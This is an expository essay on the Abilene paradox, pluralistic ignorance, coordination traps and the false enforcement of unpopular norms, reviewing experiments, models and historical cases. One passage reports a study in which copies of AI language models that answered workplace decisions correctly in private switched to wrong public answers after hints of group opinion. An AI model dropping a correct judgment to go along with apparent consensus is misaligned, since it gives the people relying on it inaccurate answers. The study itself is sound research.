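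A few researchers have studied the paradox more systematically. In Uganda, Vincent Bagire interviewed 68 employees of Makerere University Business School about a 2006 meeting where the staff association voted to support a lawsuit against the education ministry, with each member to contribute to the legal costs. Most of those interviewed had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought that others strongly supported it. This is the pattern Harvey described, in a much larger group. But the interviews took place after the vote, so the employees' accounts may reflect hindsight.

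In *The Role of the Abilene Paradox in Group Requirements Elicitation Processes*, Appan, Mellarkod and Browne (2005) studied a type of meeting where future users and developers decide together what a new computer system should do. They reported that the paradox played a role in it. This matters because a company could spend months building features that nobody wanted, even though everyone had asked for them. However, the finding doesn't show how often the paradox occurs in such meetings.

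In 2023, Lia Flores, Rachel Mannahan and Jinyeong Sohn reported the results of an online experiment with more than 600 participants. People who generally cared more about how their choices affected others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially if they were not the first to speak. Both results fit the story of the family in Coleman, where people agreed out of kindness and the later speakers had heard more people say yes. Harvey's theory emphasizes fear, so it gives less reason to expect the first result. But the researchers could only measure people's concern for others, not assign it at random, so a related trait may be responsible.

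The most tightly controlled experiment used AI language models instead of people. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) posed 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer, to four copies of the same model. Each copy first decided alone. It then read comments that hinted at what the group favored, decided publicly, and guessed the others' private decisions. In another condition, it saw those private decisions before choosing.

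Across nine models, in 10 to 47 percent of decisions, at least three of the four copies were right when deciding alone but no more than one was still right in public. The most susceptible model was right 77 percent of the time alone, 29 percent after reading the comments, and 77 percent after seeing the others' private decisions.

The researchers wrote the comments, so these models did not mislead one another as the family did. The researchers also did not ask for a second private decision after the comments, so a copy that changed its answer may have been persuaded rather than merely going along. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the private decisions could have helped simply because those decisions contained useful answers, whatever the model believed about the others.

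An experiment could deal with the problem of hindsight by recording people's preferences beforehand. Each member of a group of four would privately write "go" or "stay", and the group would then choose between an outing and staying in. Those who went would be randomly given a good meal or a bad one. If people who had written "go" later claimed that they had never wanted to, and did so mainly after a bad meal, some supposed trips to Abilene would turn out to be ordinary outings that went wrong. The notes would also show how many groups went even though all four members had written "stay".

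## When everyone knows and the practice still persists

The manager could read the personnel department's survey aloud, making it common knowledge in Maria's office that all thirty would rather leave at six. Somebody would still have to leave first. If leaving first is worse than working another evening, and nobody can count on the others to follow, all thirty may stay even though they know what the others want.

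Some economists think an unwanted practice can survive after everyone learns that others don't want it either, because each person still does best by conforming as long as the others do. Others think it usually collapses at that point, because the misjudgment was what sustained it. Laboratory experiments have supported both views, and which one is right seems to depend largely on how much the first person to abandon the practice stands to lose.

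### The cost of going first

In 2001, William Brock and Steven Durlauf published a model of choices that people make partly to match others. Each person either keeps to the old practice, written as −1, or switches to a new one, written as +1. Her payoff is

private value of her choice + J × her choice × the average choice of the others

The number J measures how much matching matters. The second part adds J to her payoff if everyone else makes the same choice as she does, and subtracts J if everyone else makes the opposite choice.

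Suppose a group of six has J = 4, and every member privately values staying at 0 and switching at 6. If all six stay, each gets 4. A person who switches alone gets 6 − 4 = 2. If all six switch, each gets 6 + 4 = 10.

| Others who have switched | Average choice of the others | Payoff from staying | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 of 5 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
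| 3 of 5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | −4 | 10 |

As in the coordination game with Maria and Tom, nobody gains by being the only one to leave the old practice. But once one person has switched, each of the others gains by following, because switching then gives them 3.6 points and staying gives them 2.4. If the group chooses repeatedly and the others follow in the next round, the first person to switch loses 2 points once and then gets 10 a round instead of 4. A group that knows its members' preferences can therefore end the practice if just one person will accept a small loss for one round.

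If she doesn't know what the others want, the same step looks much less attractive. If the other five privately prefer the old practice by 6 points, none of them will follow her, and she will go on getting 2 instead of 4 until she gives up. The group can therefore keep a practice that it would drop if its members knew what the others wanted.

A larger group is harder to change. With these payoffs, a person gains by switching if more than one eighth of the others already have. In a group of five, one person switching is enough, but in an office of thirty, four of the other twenty-nine must switch first, so a lone leader would have no followers. If switching had a private value of only 2, eleven of the twenty-nine would have to switch first.

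### Two experiments with opposite results

*'Everybody's doing it'* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2025) reports an experiment from 2016 or earlier that compared the two views using a version of Brock and Durlauf's payoff. Participants repeatedly chose between two "doors". Most of them did better with one door in the first half and with the other in the second, but they didn't know this in advance. Groups whose members learned one another's preferences soon left the old door, while groups without that information tended to stay with it. Strong rewards for matching others' choices also made groups more likely to stay with the old door. These results favor pluralistic ignorance as the explanation.

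Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, found that some groups kept to an old norm although their members had no reason to misjudge one another's preferences. They ran 54 sessions with 1,020 students in San Diego, usually with 20 people in a group. In each of 31 rounds, the computer paired the participants at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. In every later round, each person who still preferred blue had a 10 percent chance of switching permanently to a preference for green. The participants knew this rate, so they could work out that a majority would probably prefer green by round 8 and nearly everyone by the end.

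The same researchers' earlier draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), lists the payoffs. People earned 30 points for choosing their preferred color and 20 for choosing the other. If two partners chose different colors, each lost 4 points for every member of the group who had chosen the opposite color. Someone who chose green alone therefore lost 76 points and ended the round with −46, which was 66 fewer than the 20 she would have earned with blue. If the whole group had switched to green, she would have earned 30 points a round, 10 more than with blue.

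According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, none of the six groups with these payoffs switched, and the share choosing green never rose above 20 percent. When the researchers raised the payoff from green to 50 for those who preferred it, all six groups switched. When they instead cut the penalty to a quarter, five of the six groups switched.

Even the groups that escaped the old norm were slow to do so. With the higher payoff, a group's total earnings would have been highest if everyone had switched in round 4, but these groups took until somewhere between rounds 7 and 20 to reach the point where it was profitable to follow those who had switched. They would have earned more by choosing green from the first round, even though nobody preferred it then.

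### Why so few people will lead

To explain these results, Andreoni and colleagues give each person a threshold, which is the share of the others who must already have switched before she will:

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p

Here b is what she gains from choosing her preferred color, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which she thinks her own switch will speed up the change. For someone who expects to have no influence, γ is 0, so her threshold with the original payoffs is 0.5 − 0.5 × 10/76, or about 43 percent. The same rule gives the threshold of one eighth in the six-person example, where b is 6 and p is 8, the difference in points between matching everybody and matching nobody.

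A person will go first if her threshold is zero or lower. With the original payoffs, she would have to believe that switching now would bring the change forward by almost seven rounds. With the higher payoff from green, a round and a half is enough. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that this believed gain in rounds, γ, is normally distributed with a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. By that estimate, about one person in two hundred would go first with the original payoffs, compared with more than half with the higher payoff from green.

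This explains why a modest change in incentives had such a large effect. The model predicts that groups will almost always switch if the threshold for people without influence is below about 35 percent, and almost never if it is well above that. Its predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the four conditions that varied this threshold. The researchers estimated the two figures for γ from the experiment itself, which makes a good fit easier, but the model also did well when they estimated γ from half of the conditions and predicted the rest.

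The people who led tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conformity than the others. Even in groups that eventually switched, most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. So Maria may be right to hope that somebody else will put on a coat first.

### What accounts for the disagreement

A third experiment helps explain why knowledge was enough for one set of groups and not for the other. In *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) had 288 students play two games of 20 rounds each in groups of 12. Everyone began by preferring option X. In half the groups, exactly one more member came to prefer Y each round, so all twelve preferred it by round 13. In the other half, there was a 75 percent chance each round that one more member would come to prefer Y. Participants knew these rules.

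Each person's payoff was a dollar amount multiplied by the share of the group, including herself, that made the same choice. The amount was $9 for the option she preferred. For the other option, it was $3 in groups with low pressure to conform and $6.43 in groups with high pressure. Under high pressure, someone who chose Y alone got one twelfth of $9, or 75 cents, instead of the $6.43 she would have earned by joining the others.

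All twelve groups with low pressure switched to Y, and so did ten of the twelve with high pressure. The other two stayed almost entirely with X through both games, even in the later rounds when every member preferred Y. These payoffs can therefore produce such a trap, but it was much rarer than in San Diego.

The table compares the conditions from the point of view of someone who prefers the new option. The figures for Duffy and Lafky are in dollars, and those for Andreoni and colleagues are in points.

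| Condition | Loss from switching alone | Gain if everyone switches | Others who must switch before following pays | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-person example | 2 | 6 | 1 of 5 | – |
| Duffy and Lafky, low pressure | 2.25 | 6.00 | 3 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Duffy and Lafky, high pressure | 5.68 | 2.57 | 5 of 11 | 10 of 12 |
| Andreoni and colleagues, lower penalty | 9 | 10 | 5 of 19 | 5 of 6 |
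| Andreoni and colleagues, higher payoff | 46 | 30 | 6 of 19 | 6 of 6 |
| Andreoni and colleagues, original payoffs | 66 | 10 | 9 of 19 | 0 of 6 |

The number of people who have to switch can't be the whole explanation. Duffy and Lafky's high-pressure groups needed nearly as large a share of the others to switch as the San Diego groups that never changed. But the first person to switch in Duffy and Lafky's groups risked about twice what she could gain per round, compared with almost seven times in San Diego.

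The payment methods widened this difference. Andreoni and colleagues paid for every round, at three cents a point, so a lone attempt cost $1.98 for the chance to gain 30 cents a round. Duffy and Lafky paid for one randomly chosen round in each game, so on average a lone attempt cost 28 cents for the chance to gain 13 cents a round. Duffy and Lafky's groups were also smaller, which made each person's choice easier to notice. Because the two designs differed in so many ways, it is hard to say how much each difference mattered.

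The six-person example may explain why Smerdon and colleagues found that information mattered so much. If one or two people can start a change by accepting a small loss, the main thing that can stop them is doubt about whether anyone else wants to follow. Removing that doubt is not enough when, as in San Diego, those who go first would lose far more than they would gain if the change succeeded.

The experiments also differed in what participants knew. Smerdon and colleagues' uninformed participants did not know whether the others' preferences had changed at all, while those in Duffy and Lafky's groups with random changes were unsure only how far the change had gone. This mild uncertainty made no clear difference once Duffy and Lafky accounted for how many members actually preferred Y. A person can be unsure whether nineteen or twenty-three of her colleagues want to leave at six and still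 be sure that most do.

### Knowing what others want and knowing what they will do

Andreoni and colleagues tried several ways of helping groups switch colors without changing the basic payoffs. The most successful was a poll in round 14 that asked all participants which color they wanted the group to choose from then on. Everyone saw the result just before choosing, and five of six groups switched.

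The poll added little to what members knew about each other's preferences, because by then they could work out that about three quarters of the group would prefer green. But it gave them a common moment to act, because everyone knew from the start when it would take place, and after a clear result each person could expect the others to expect a change. The Swedish government gave drivers a similar moment in 1967. All traffic had to stop at 4:50 in the morning, move to the right side of the road, and wait until 5:00 before driving on (Efferson, 2021, *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*).

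In another condition, the instructions described how preferences had developed in other groups, and four of six groups switched. VoxEU reports a combined total for this condition and the poll of ten of twelve groups instead of nine, which hardly affects the conclusion. Groups in both conditions switched clearly more often than those in the original condition, but with only six groups in each, the success rates are uncertain.

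Showing participants the group's choices immediately, instead of one round later, helped much less. Only one of six groups switched, and participants made fewer attempts to start a change than before. With prompt feedback, potential leaders mainly saw that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue.

To reward leaders, the researchers offered a bonus to the four people who had chosen the final majority color for longest. This produced leaders in all six groups, but only three of the groups switched. The bonus gave the fifth or sixth person no reason to join, and a failed attempt left the leaders and their mismatched partners worse off. If Maria's manager offered a prize to the first four people to leave at six, those four might go home every evening while the other twenty-six stayed at their desks.

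Allowing participants to set the penalties themselves didn't help either, since five of six groups set them high enough to stay with blue.

### A minority that refuses to give in

The volunteers in San Diego could go back to blue when an attempt failed, and most attempts failed. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a minority never goes back. They asked online groups of 20 to 30 people to agree on a name for a pictured face and rewarded pairs who gave the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates had little effect when they made up well below a quarter of the group, but when they reached about a quarter, the rest of the group adopted the new name.

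This experiment shows that a committed minority can overturn a convention while still far short of a majority. It doesn't show that such a minority will form, because the researchers supplied it. The names were also arbitrary, so members' only stake in which one they used was agreeing with each other.

Centola and colleagues expect the necessary size to vary with the setting, so a quarter is not a general law either. With the original payoffs in San Diego, the others would still have been better off with blue even if a quarter of the group had chosen green. In the office, persistence may be what matters. Five people who leave at six every evening for a month give the others a reason to expect them to leave again, which a single evening would not.

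### Pledges to end footbinding and genital cutting

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that footbinding in China and female genital cutting in Africa were coordination failures of this kind. In his account, families bound their daughters' feet because other families expected it of a bride. Parents who disliked the practice still had reason to continue it, because a daughter with natural feet might not find a husband. Learning that other parents disliked it too would not help unless those parents' sons would marry her.

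Reformers in the late nineteenth century founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first practical, because members' daughters could marry members' sons. A society needed only enough families to marry among themselves, so it did not have to convince all of China. Mackie reported that in Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, footbinding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to zero in 1919, after surviving for centuries.

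Mackie suggested that public pledges could end genital cutting in the same way. In 1997, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara, who had attended classes run by the organization Tostan, announced that they would stop. Nearby villages that intermarried with theirs soon joined a wider declaration, and thousands of communities have since made similar ones. These pledges fit Mackie's theory, but a public declaration doesn't prove that every family stopped. The classes also covered health and human rights, so some parents may have changed their minds about cutting itself.

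Charles Efferson and colleagues tested the theory in Sudan in 2015. If families mainly need to match their neighbors, nearly every family in a community would cut its daughters, or almost none would. In the state of Gezira, the researchers visited 45 communities and estimated how many girls starting school had recently been cut. Since parents might not answer truthfully, the researchers looked for traces of henna, which families there traditionally put on a girl's feet when she is cut.

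The rates varied smoothly from low to high, without the gap in the middle that the theory predicts. Families with different practices lived side by side, and attitudes differed widely within communities. This is strong evidence against a simple version of Mackie's theory in that part of Sudan, because many families evidently did not need most of their neighbors to change with them.

Social pressure may be present even in a village where only some families follow the practice. Families may feel pressure to match their neighbors and still differ in how much they value the practice. Those who dislike it most will stop early, while others continue even after most of the village has stopped, so the village can remain divided. A village may also contain several groups that marry mainly among themselves, with nearly everyone following the practice in some groups and almost no one in others.

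Other researchers question the role of marriage. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues found in 2011 that in Senegal and the Gambia, cutting had more to do with acceptance by other women than with finding a husband. Coordination may still matter there, but a pledge among the parents of future brides and grooms would leave out the older women whose approval counts. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in 2017 that footbinding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that it declined when factory-made cloth made their work less valuable. On this account, the pledges may have helped urban reformers more than they helped farming families.

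In 2020, Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr used mathematical models to examine the consequences for campaigns. They found that differences between families can severely limit how far a change spreads, even if everybody tends to conform. Campaigns often begin with the people who are easiest to persuade, but this leaves the families who are hardest to persuade, and the first group's example may not influence them. The models suggest that starting with a representative sample is a safer way to spread the change.

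A joint pledge is therefore most useful where families already want to stop cutting and are waiting for one another. If they disagree about the practice itself, someone has to persuade them first. A Sudanese experiment published in 2016 tried this with films in which members of an extended family argue about cutting. Viewers' attitudes toward uncut girls improved, but the researchers didn't measure later cutting, so the experiment can't show how many families acted on those attitudes.

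### Why a regime can look stable and then fall

The same waiting can keep an unpopular government in power. Kuran explained the revolutions of 1989 by preference falsification. People who dissented openly could lose their jobs or their freedom, but the risk to each person fell as more people protested. Each person therefore had a threshold, the number of others who would have to protest before she joined them.

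Suppose a town has ten citizens, all of whom would like the government to go, with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first citizen protests regardless of what the others do. Nobody joins her, because the next two will protest only if they see two people already protesting. The government therefore appears to have nine supporters and one eccentric opponent.

Then the police arrest the brother of one of the two citizens with a threshold of 2. Her anger lowers her threshold to 1, so she joins the first protester. Now that two people are protesting, the other citizen, whose threshold is still 2, joins them. Three protesters bring out the person with a threshold of 3, and so on, until a small change in one person has brought all ten into the square.

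A much larger change can have no effect. If the arrest had reduced the seven highest thresholds to 3, the average threshold would have fallen from 4.6 to 2.5, but there would still be only one protester, because nobody would have a threshold of 1. An observer who measured average anger would expect more unrest in this town than in the one where the government fell.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced this way of modeling crowds in 1978. In *Modelling social norms*, x is the share of people now taking part, and F(x), the share whose thresholds are below x, is the share who will take part next. The crowd stops growing where F(x) equals x. There can be several such points, and a small change in thresholds can remove the one where a society has settled.

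Someone who knew only that all ten citizens oppose the government would not see this weakness, because it depends on how many others must act before each citizen will. The citizens themselves may not know their own thresholds until the moment comes. When a research institute asked East Germans in 1990 whether they had expected the revolution a year earlier, 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The real share may have been even higher, because people tend to remember having expected what later happened.

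A group outside politics can break its silence just as quickly. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose sexual abuse of actresses had been an open secret in Hollywood. Anyone who spoke about it risked her career. The New York Times published an investigation on October 5, 2017, and by mid-December 84 women had told their stories. The investigation made it less risky to be the next to speak, but it also informed many people outside the industry, so some of them were reacting to new information.

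Laboratory groups show the same pattern of late but rapid change. In Duffy and Lafky's experiment, participants went against their own preferences in about a tenth of their choices when pressure to conform was low, and in a quarter to a third when it was high. The high-pressure groups that changed did so later, but once a quarter of their members had chosen the new option, the rest followed within one to two and a half rounds on average. The low-pressure groups took four or more rounds.

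After a government falls, its former supporters have reason to hide what they think. An official who believed in the old order may say he was only pretending, and neighbors who really were pretending can't easily tell the difference. Kuran thought this was one reason revolutions that nobody predicted look inevitable afterwards. A survey of the town after the protest may therefore overstate how many people had always opposed the government.

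## Why people enforce norms they dislike

A citizen who dislikes her government may keep quiet because the police could arrest her. In the office, Maria has to worry about Tom's remark on half days, although he wants to go home too.

Fear of similar remarks explains why Tom stays until eight, but not why he makes one himself. When people press others to do something, they usually want it done. But Tom would be better off if Maria left, because he could then follow her with less risk. He could also just say nothing.

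In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest that in many groups people do criticize those who break an unpopular norm, and that they do so for the same reason they comply, which is pressure from the group. They point out that if people like Tom were rare, and everyone feared criticism that hardly anyone would voice, the norm would be fragile, because it could collapse as soon as one person broke it and nothing happened.

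### Criticizing others to look sincere

People who believe in a norm often care why others follow it. A colleague who thinks serious employees work late will not be impressed by someone who stays only to be seen, because that person will leave early whenever nobody is looking. People who comply under pressure therefore have to worry about seeming insincere as well as about breaking the rule. The illusion of transparency adds to the worry, because they may think their reluctance shows.

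Tom can deal with this worry by criticizing Maria. If he only stayed late, he might be doing it for approval, but if he also objects when others leave, he seems to care about the rule. His remark is easy to make, and it adds to the pressure that made him stay.

Centola and his coauthors see the same process in witch hunts. People accused of witchcraft could save themselves by naming others, and anxious neighbors could make accusations to show that they were on the right side. In principle, a whole town could take part even if nobody in it believed in witches.

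Groups sometimes ask members to declare that they are sincere. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) mentions an oath that University of California employees must declare they take "freely, without any mental reservation". But an employee with reservations can sign it as easily as anyone else, so the signature is little evidence of sincerity.

Some groups also have a second rule that requires members to enforce the first. Under certain honor codes, a student who fails to report a cheat is guilty too, so a student who reports a friend may simply be obeying that second rule. The explanation based on sincerity does not need such a rule and works better without one, because voluntary criticism is more convincing evidence of what the critic believes.

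### A model of false enforcement

Centola, Willer and Macy built a computer model to test whether a few believers could start this process in a population that mostly opposed the norm. The model places 1,000 simulated people, called agents, on a grid where each has eight neighbors. A few agents are true believers, who support the norm, and the rest are disbelievers, who privately oppose it.

Each agent has a strength of conviction, S, between 0 and 1. Believers have an S of 1, so no amount of pressure changes their behavior. Disbelievers' convictions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. Enforcing a norm also takes effort, K, which the researchers set at 0.125, or one neighbor in eight.

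The pressure on a disbeliever is the share of her neighbors who press others to follow the norm, minus the share who press others to break it. Her behavior depends on three rules:

- She follows the norm if the pressure is greater than S.
- She also presses others to follow it if the pressure is greater than S + K. This is false enforcement.
- If she is breaking the norm, she presses others to break it too when S × (the share of her neighbors who follow it) is greater than K.

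The last rule describes true enforcement, where people press for what they want. Believers use the same formula, but they press others to follow the norm. Since their S is 1, they do so whenever more than one eighth of their neighbors are breaking it. Stronger conviction therefore makes true enforcement more likely and false enforcement less likely.

Suppose Tom has an S of 0.2 and eight colleagues near his desk. If two of them criticize people who leave early, the pressure on him is 0.25. He stays late but says nothing. If a third joins in, the pressure rises to 0.375, which is above 0.2 + 0.125, and he starts criticizing people too. The table gives the shares for all disbelievers.

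| Net number of neighbors enforcing the norm | Pressure | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 100% | 99% |

At the start, all agents do what they privately prefer, and nobody pressures anyone else. If three believers occupy adjacent squares in a vertical line, each has at least six neighbors who are breaking the norm, so all three begin to enforce it.

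The disbelievers to the left and right of the middle believer each have all three believers as neighbors, so the pressure on them is 3/8. That is enough to make any disbeliever with an S below 0.25, about two thirds of them, enforce the norm. If both do, the four disbelievers beside the ends of the line will each have three enforcing neighbors too. Once those four join, the whole three-by-three block is enforcing the norm, and the agents just outside it come under the same pressure.

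As the norm spreads outward, the believers stop enforcing it because all their neighbors now follow it. The disbelievers keep enforcing it because each is still under pressure from the others.

The process can also fail at the first step. If a disbeliever beside the line has a strength of conviction, S, above 1/3, she will press the believers to stop, and a pressure of 3/8 is too weak to make her enforce the norm. The researchers' illustration shows the same two disbelievers first resisting and then enforcing, which the equations don't allow. This doesn't affect the main point, because most disbelievers have weaker convictions and would not resist at this stage.

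### Where the norm spreads and where it fails

The norm almost always took over when the researchers placed five believers close together among 995 disbelievers, but it didn't spread when they scattered the five at random. A lone believer puts a pressure of only 1/8 on each neighbor. This makes about a third of the neighbors comply but none enforce the norm, so the pressure doesn't reach anyone else.

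The five believers also failed to spread enforcement when every agent reacted to the whole population instead of to eight neighbors. Five agents in a thousand create a pressure of about 0.005, far too little to make anyone else enforce the norm. If all 1,000 agents were already enforcing it, they would continue, since nobody would want to be the only one to break it. But a population that starts without widespread enforcement will not reach that state unless about a third of its members are believers.

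Even 200 believers would be too few, and the equations suggest why. Pressure from the believers makes the least committed disbelievers comply. As compliance spreads, the most determined disbelievers start pressing people to break the norm. By a rough calculation, the two sides balance at a net pressure of about 0.09, below the 0.125 needed before any disbeliever enforces the norm.

Adding believers can also make the norm less effective. Centola and his coauthors found conditions where five believers could secure compliance that 500 could not. Believers stop enforcing the norm once nearly everyone around them complies. In a population of 900 believers and 100 disbelievers who all observe one another, only a tenth of the population breaks the norm, which is less than the one eighth that believers tolerate, so they leave the disbelievers alone. Disbelievers who enforce the norm are less tolerant,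 because they respond to pressure from others and keep enforcing even when everyone complies.

When believers live together, those at the edge of their area always have disbelievers next door, however many believers there are. They therefore keep enforcing the norm, and it spreads from there.

The researchers then replaced some ties between neighbors with ties to random agents elsewhere. Such long-distance ties usually help news or disease spread, but here they hindered the spread of the norm. Replacing fewer than 1 percent of the ties made little difference. Above 1 percent, the norm spread less often and less far, and above 10 percent it did not spread at all.

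This happens because false enforcement requires pressure from several people at once. On the original grid, two agents who are two squares apart in the same row share three neighbors. If those three enforce the norm, they can make both agents enforce it. With more random ties, the two agents may share only one neighbor, and pressure from one neighbor can make a person comply with the norm but not enforce it.

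In a further version, disbelievers who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. Surprisingly, these conversions brought the norm down. In a typical run, everyone followed the norm by round 80, but it suddenly began to collapse around round 560, and by round 600 two thirds of the population were refusing to comply.

Disbelievers with the weakest convictions convert first. A convert no longer has to prove her sincerity, and her new belief is too weak to make her enforce a norm that nearly everyone already follows. So she stops pressing her neighbors, and some of them then stop pressing theirs. If each agent acts once per round, only about one in seven disbelievers can have converted by the time of the collapse.

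This result depends on the assumption that converts become quiet. If new believers were as zealous as the original ones, conversion would probably strengthen the norm. The model can't show which assumption fits a particular group.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of the results held when the researchers changed the model. Cascades still occurred when they added as many fanatical disbelievers as there were believers, and when they used irregular grids where agents had different numbers of neighbors. In another version, agents near their threshold could act as if they were above or below it. The norm could then spread without any believers, because a few wavering disbelievers could start the process by chance.

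Other results may be less robust. In *Social Norms (Emperor's Dilemma)*, a version of the model that anyone can run, Bradford reports that the interesting results disappear when K varies. His version differs from the original in making true enforcement harder and in counting only the neighbors who press an agent to go against her belief, without subtracting those who press the other way. But the original equations also suggest that K matters. If K were 0.25, three believers in a line could make only a third of the disbelievers beside them enforce the norm, and if it were 0.375, they could make none do so. The process therefore seems most likely where criticism is easy, as it was in Tom's remark.

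Bradford also objects to the assumption that believers enforce more when surrounded by people who disagree. He thinks it more plausible that groups press minorities to conform. A lone believer in an office of thirty might keep quiet because her colleagues could make her life unpleasant. But the model requires only a few believers to speak up, and only at the beginning.

Centola and his coauthors attribute their results to misinformation. They argue that people who live near a cluster of believers see an unrepresentative sample of the population, and that random ties make the sample more representative. But the simulated agents don't estimate how many people support the norm. They react to pressure, and would behave the same way even if they knew that 995 of the 1,000 agents opposed it. Close ties may also work differently in real groups, since Kitts found that they made members' estimates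 more accurate. The model is better understood as a trap like the one in San Diego, except that the members create the penalties themselves.

The researchers warn that their model is only one way to describe social influence. People might also conform because they think others know better, or because they wrongly expect criticism. In 2005 they knew of no study that clearly favored one of these explanations.

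The original model did not separate punishing people for what they do from punishing them for what they prefer. The later paper *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* does, and it allows either kind of punishment to be sincere or hypocritical. In its model, people who disagree can follow different practices if they value doing as they like more than conforming, but this variety may disappear once they start to punish one another.

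### Wine and vinegar

People who enforce a norm they privately oppose have good reason to hide their opposition, so Willer, Kuwabara and Macy studied this behavior in laboratory experiments instead of in the field.

In the first experiment, 52 students came in groups of six to what they thought was a study of taste. Each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine and graded them from A to F on a computer. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine with vinegar added. The grades that appeared on the screen supposedly came from the other five students, but the researchers had written them in advance.

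Four of these simulated tasters gave their grades before the student did. They rated the first cup very highly and the identical second cup even lower than the vinegar. After the student answered, a fifth simulated taster gave the first two cups the same high grade. The students then graded one another's ability to judge wine. Half believed that everyone would see these grades, and the other half believed that they would remain private.

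Of the 51 students included in the analysis, 27 conformed by rating the second cup below the first. These conformists gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the tasters who had agreed with the group when grading in public, but higher grades when grading in private. Students who had not conformed favored the dissenter in both conditions.

The main evidence for false enforcement is that the conformists marked down the dissenter in public but not in private. If they had come to believe that the second wine was worse, they should have done so in private too.

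The experiment is small, however. The 255 grades in the analysis come from only 51 people. If the 27 conformists were evenly divided, only 13 or 14 of them graded in public.

Some of the 27 students who rated the second cup lower may not have been conforming. Eleven students rated it higher than the first, although nobody had encouraged them to. If about as many rated it lower by chance, only around 16 were following the group. The students were also much less harsh on the second cup than the four simulated tasters were. With an A worth 5 points, the students gave it an average of 3.96 and the tasters gave it 2.25.

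The students may also have had little opposition to suppress. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine over an untainted one, but those students did not agree, rating the untainted wine 3.83 on average and the vinegar wine 2.78. Willer and his coauthors conclude that, without stronger pressure, people may conform and enforce only if they are somewhat unsure that the group is wrong.

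This makes it harder to apply the result to many unpopular norms. Tom is sure he would rather be at home. He may be under much more pressure than the wine drinkers were, since his career depends on people he sees every day, but the experiment doesn't show how much pressure would be enough.

### Praise for a meaningless text

In the second experiment, 76 students graded a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible and that the researchers attributed to an invented Harvard professor. Sixteen students graded it privately. The other 60 graded it publicly after four simulated readers had praised it, and then saw a fifth reader give it poor grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the average grade was 1.56 in private and 2.73 in public.

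The 60 students then graded the other readers, again either publicly or privately. In public, students who had praised the text gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the readers who had also praised it. In private, they graded both about equally.

The private grades are less convincing here than in the wine experiment. A student who secretly thought the text was nonsense should have preferred the reader who criticized it. Equal grades could mean that the students admired the dissenter's courage but not his judgment, that some had been partly persuaded, or that some agreed with the dissenter and others did not.

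Neither experiment recorded what each student privately thought before hearing the others. The researchers didn't ask because people who have stated an opinion may feel obliged to act consistently with it. Instead, they inferred private opinions from the private grades and from other students who judged the wine or text alone. This is reasonable evidence about the average student, but it doesn't show whether any particular student was a false enforcer.

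The students' motives are also uncertain. In the public condition, each student graded first and knew that the others would grade her next. A conformist may have praised the majority hoping for good grades in return, without worrying about her sincerity. She may also have wanted to avoid contradicting herself, since praising the dissenter would have meant admitting that her own rating was wrong. Either motive would make the public grades differ from the private ones.

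Still, students in both experiments penalized someone in public whom they did not penalize in private. The reason may not matter much to the dissenter, since a colleague who criticizes Maria to please the manager puts as much pressure on her as one who does it to look sincere.

The setting also limits what the experiments show. A judgment about wine is not quite a rule about how people should behave, and the students were strangers who could criticize someone without consequences for themselves. Willer and his coauthors expect false enforcement to be more common in groups whose members depend on one another for approval, and less common where enforcers face serious consequences.

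### Do observers believe the enforcer?

False enforcement can make people seem sincere only if others take it at face value. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested this with 45 other students. The students read the same meaningless text and then learned about someone in a fictitious earlier study. In a group discussion, this person and one other member had praised the text, and another had criticized it.

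Half the students learned that a man who had praised a text in a discussion rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The rest learned that he had given both a 5. All the students then guessed how he had rated the text in a confidential questionnaire before the discussion. The average guess was 7.73 among students who saw him mark down the critic and 6.31 among the others. The first group also suspected him less of pretending to like the text.

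So the signal worked, even though people could easily have suspected pretense. But these students had not themselves conformed beforehand. Someone who had praised a text she did not understand, and then criticized a dissenter to hide it, might be quicker to suspect others of doing the same.

Everyday sayings suggest that people do suspect that those who enforce a norm secretly break it. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, cite a Chinese saying that the one who shouts "catch the thief" is the thief. They think observers become suspicious only when hidden rule-breakers have reason to fear exposure and the enforcer has spoken up without being asked.

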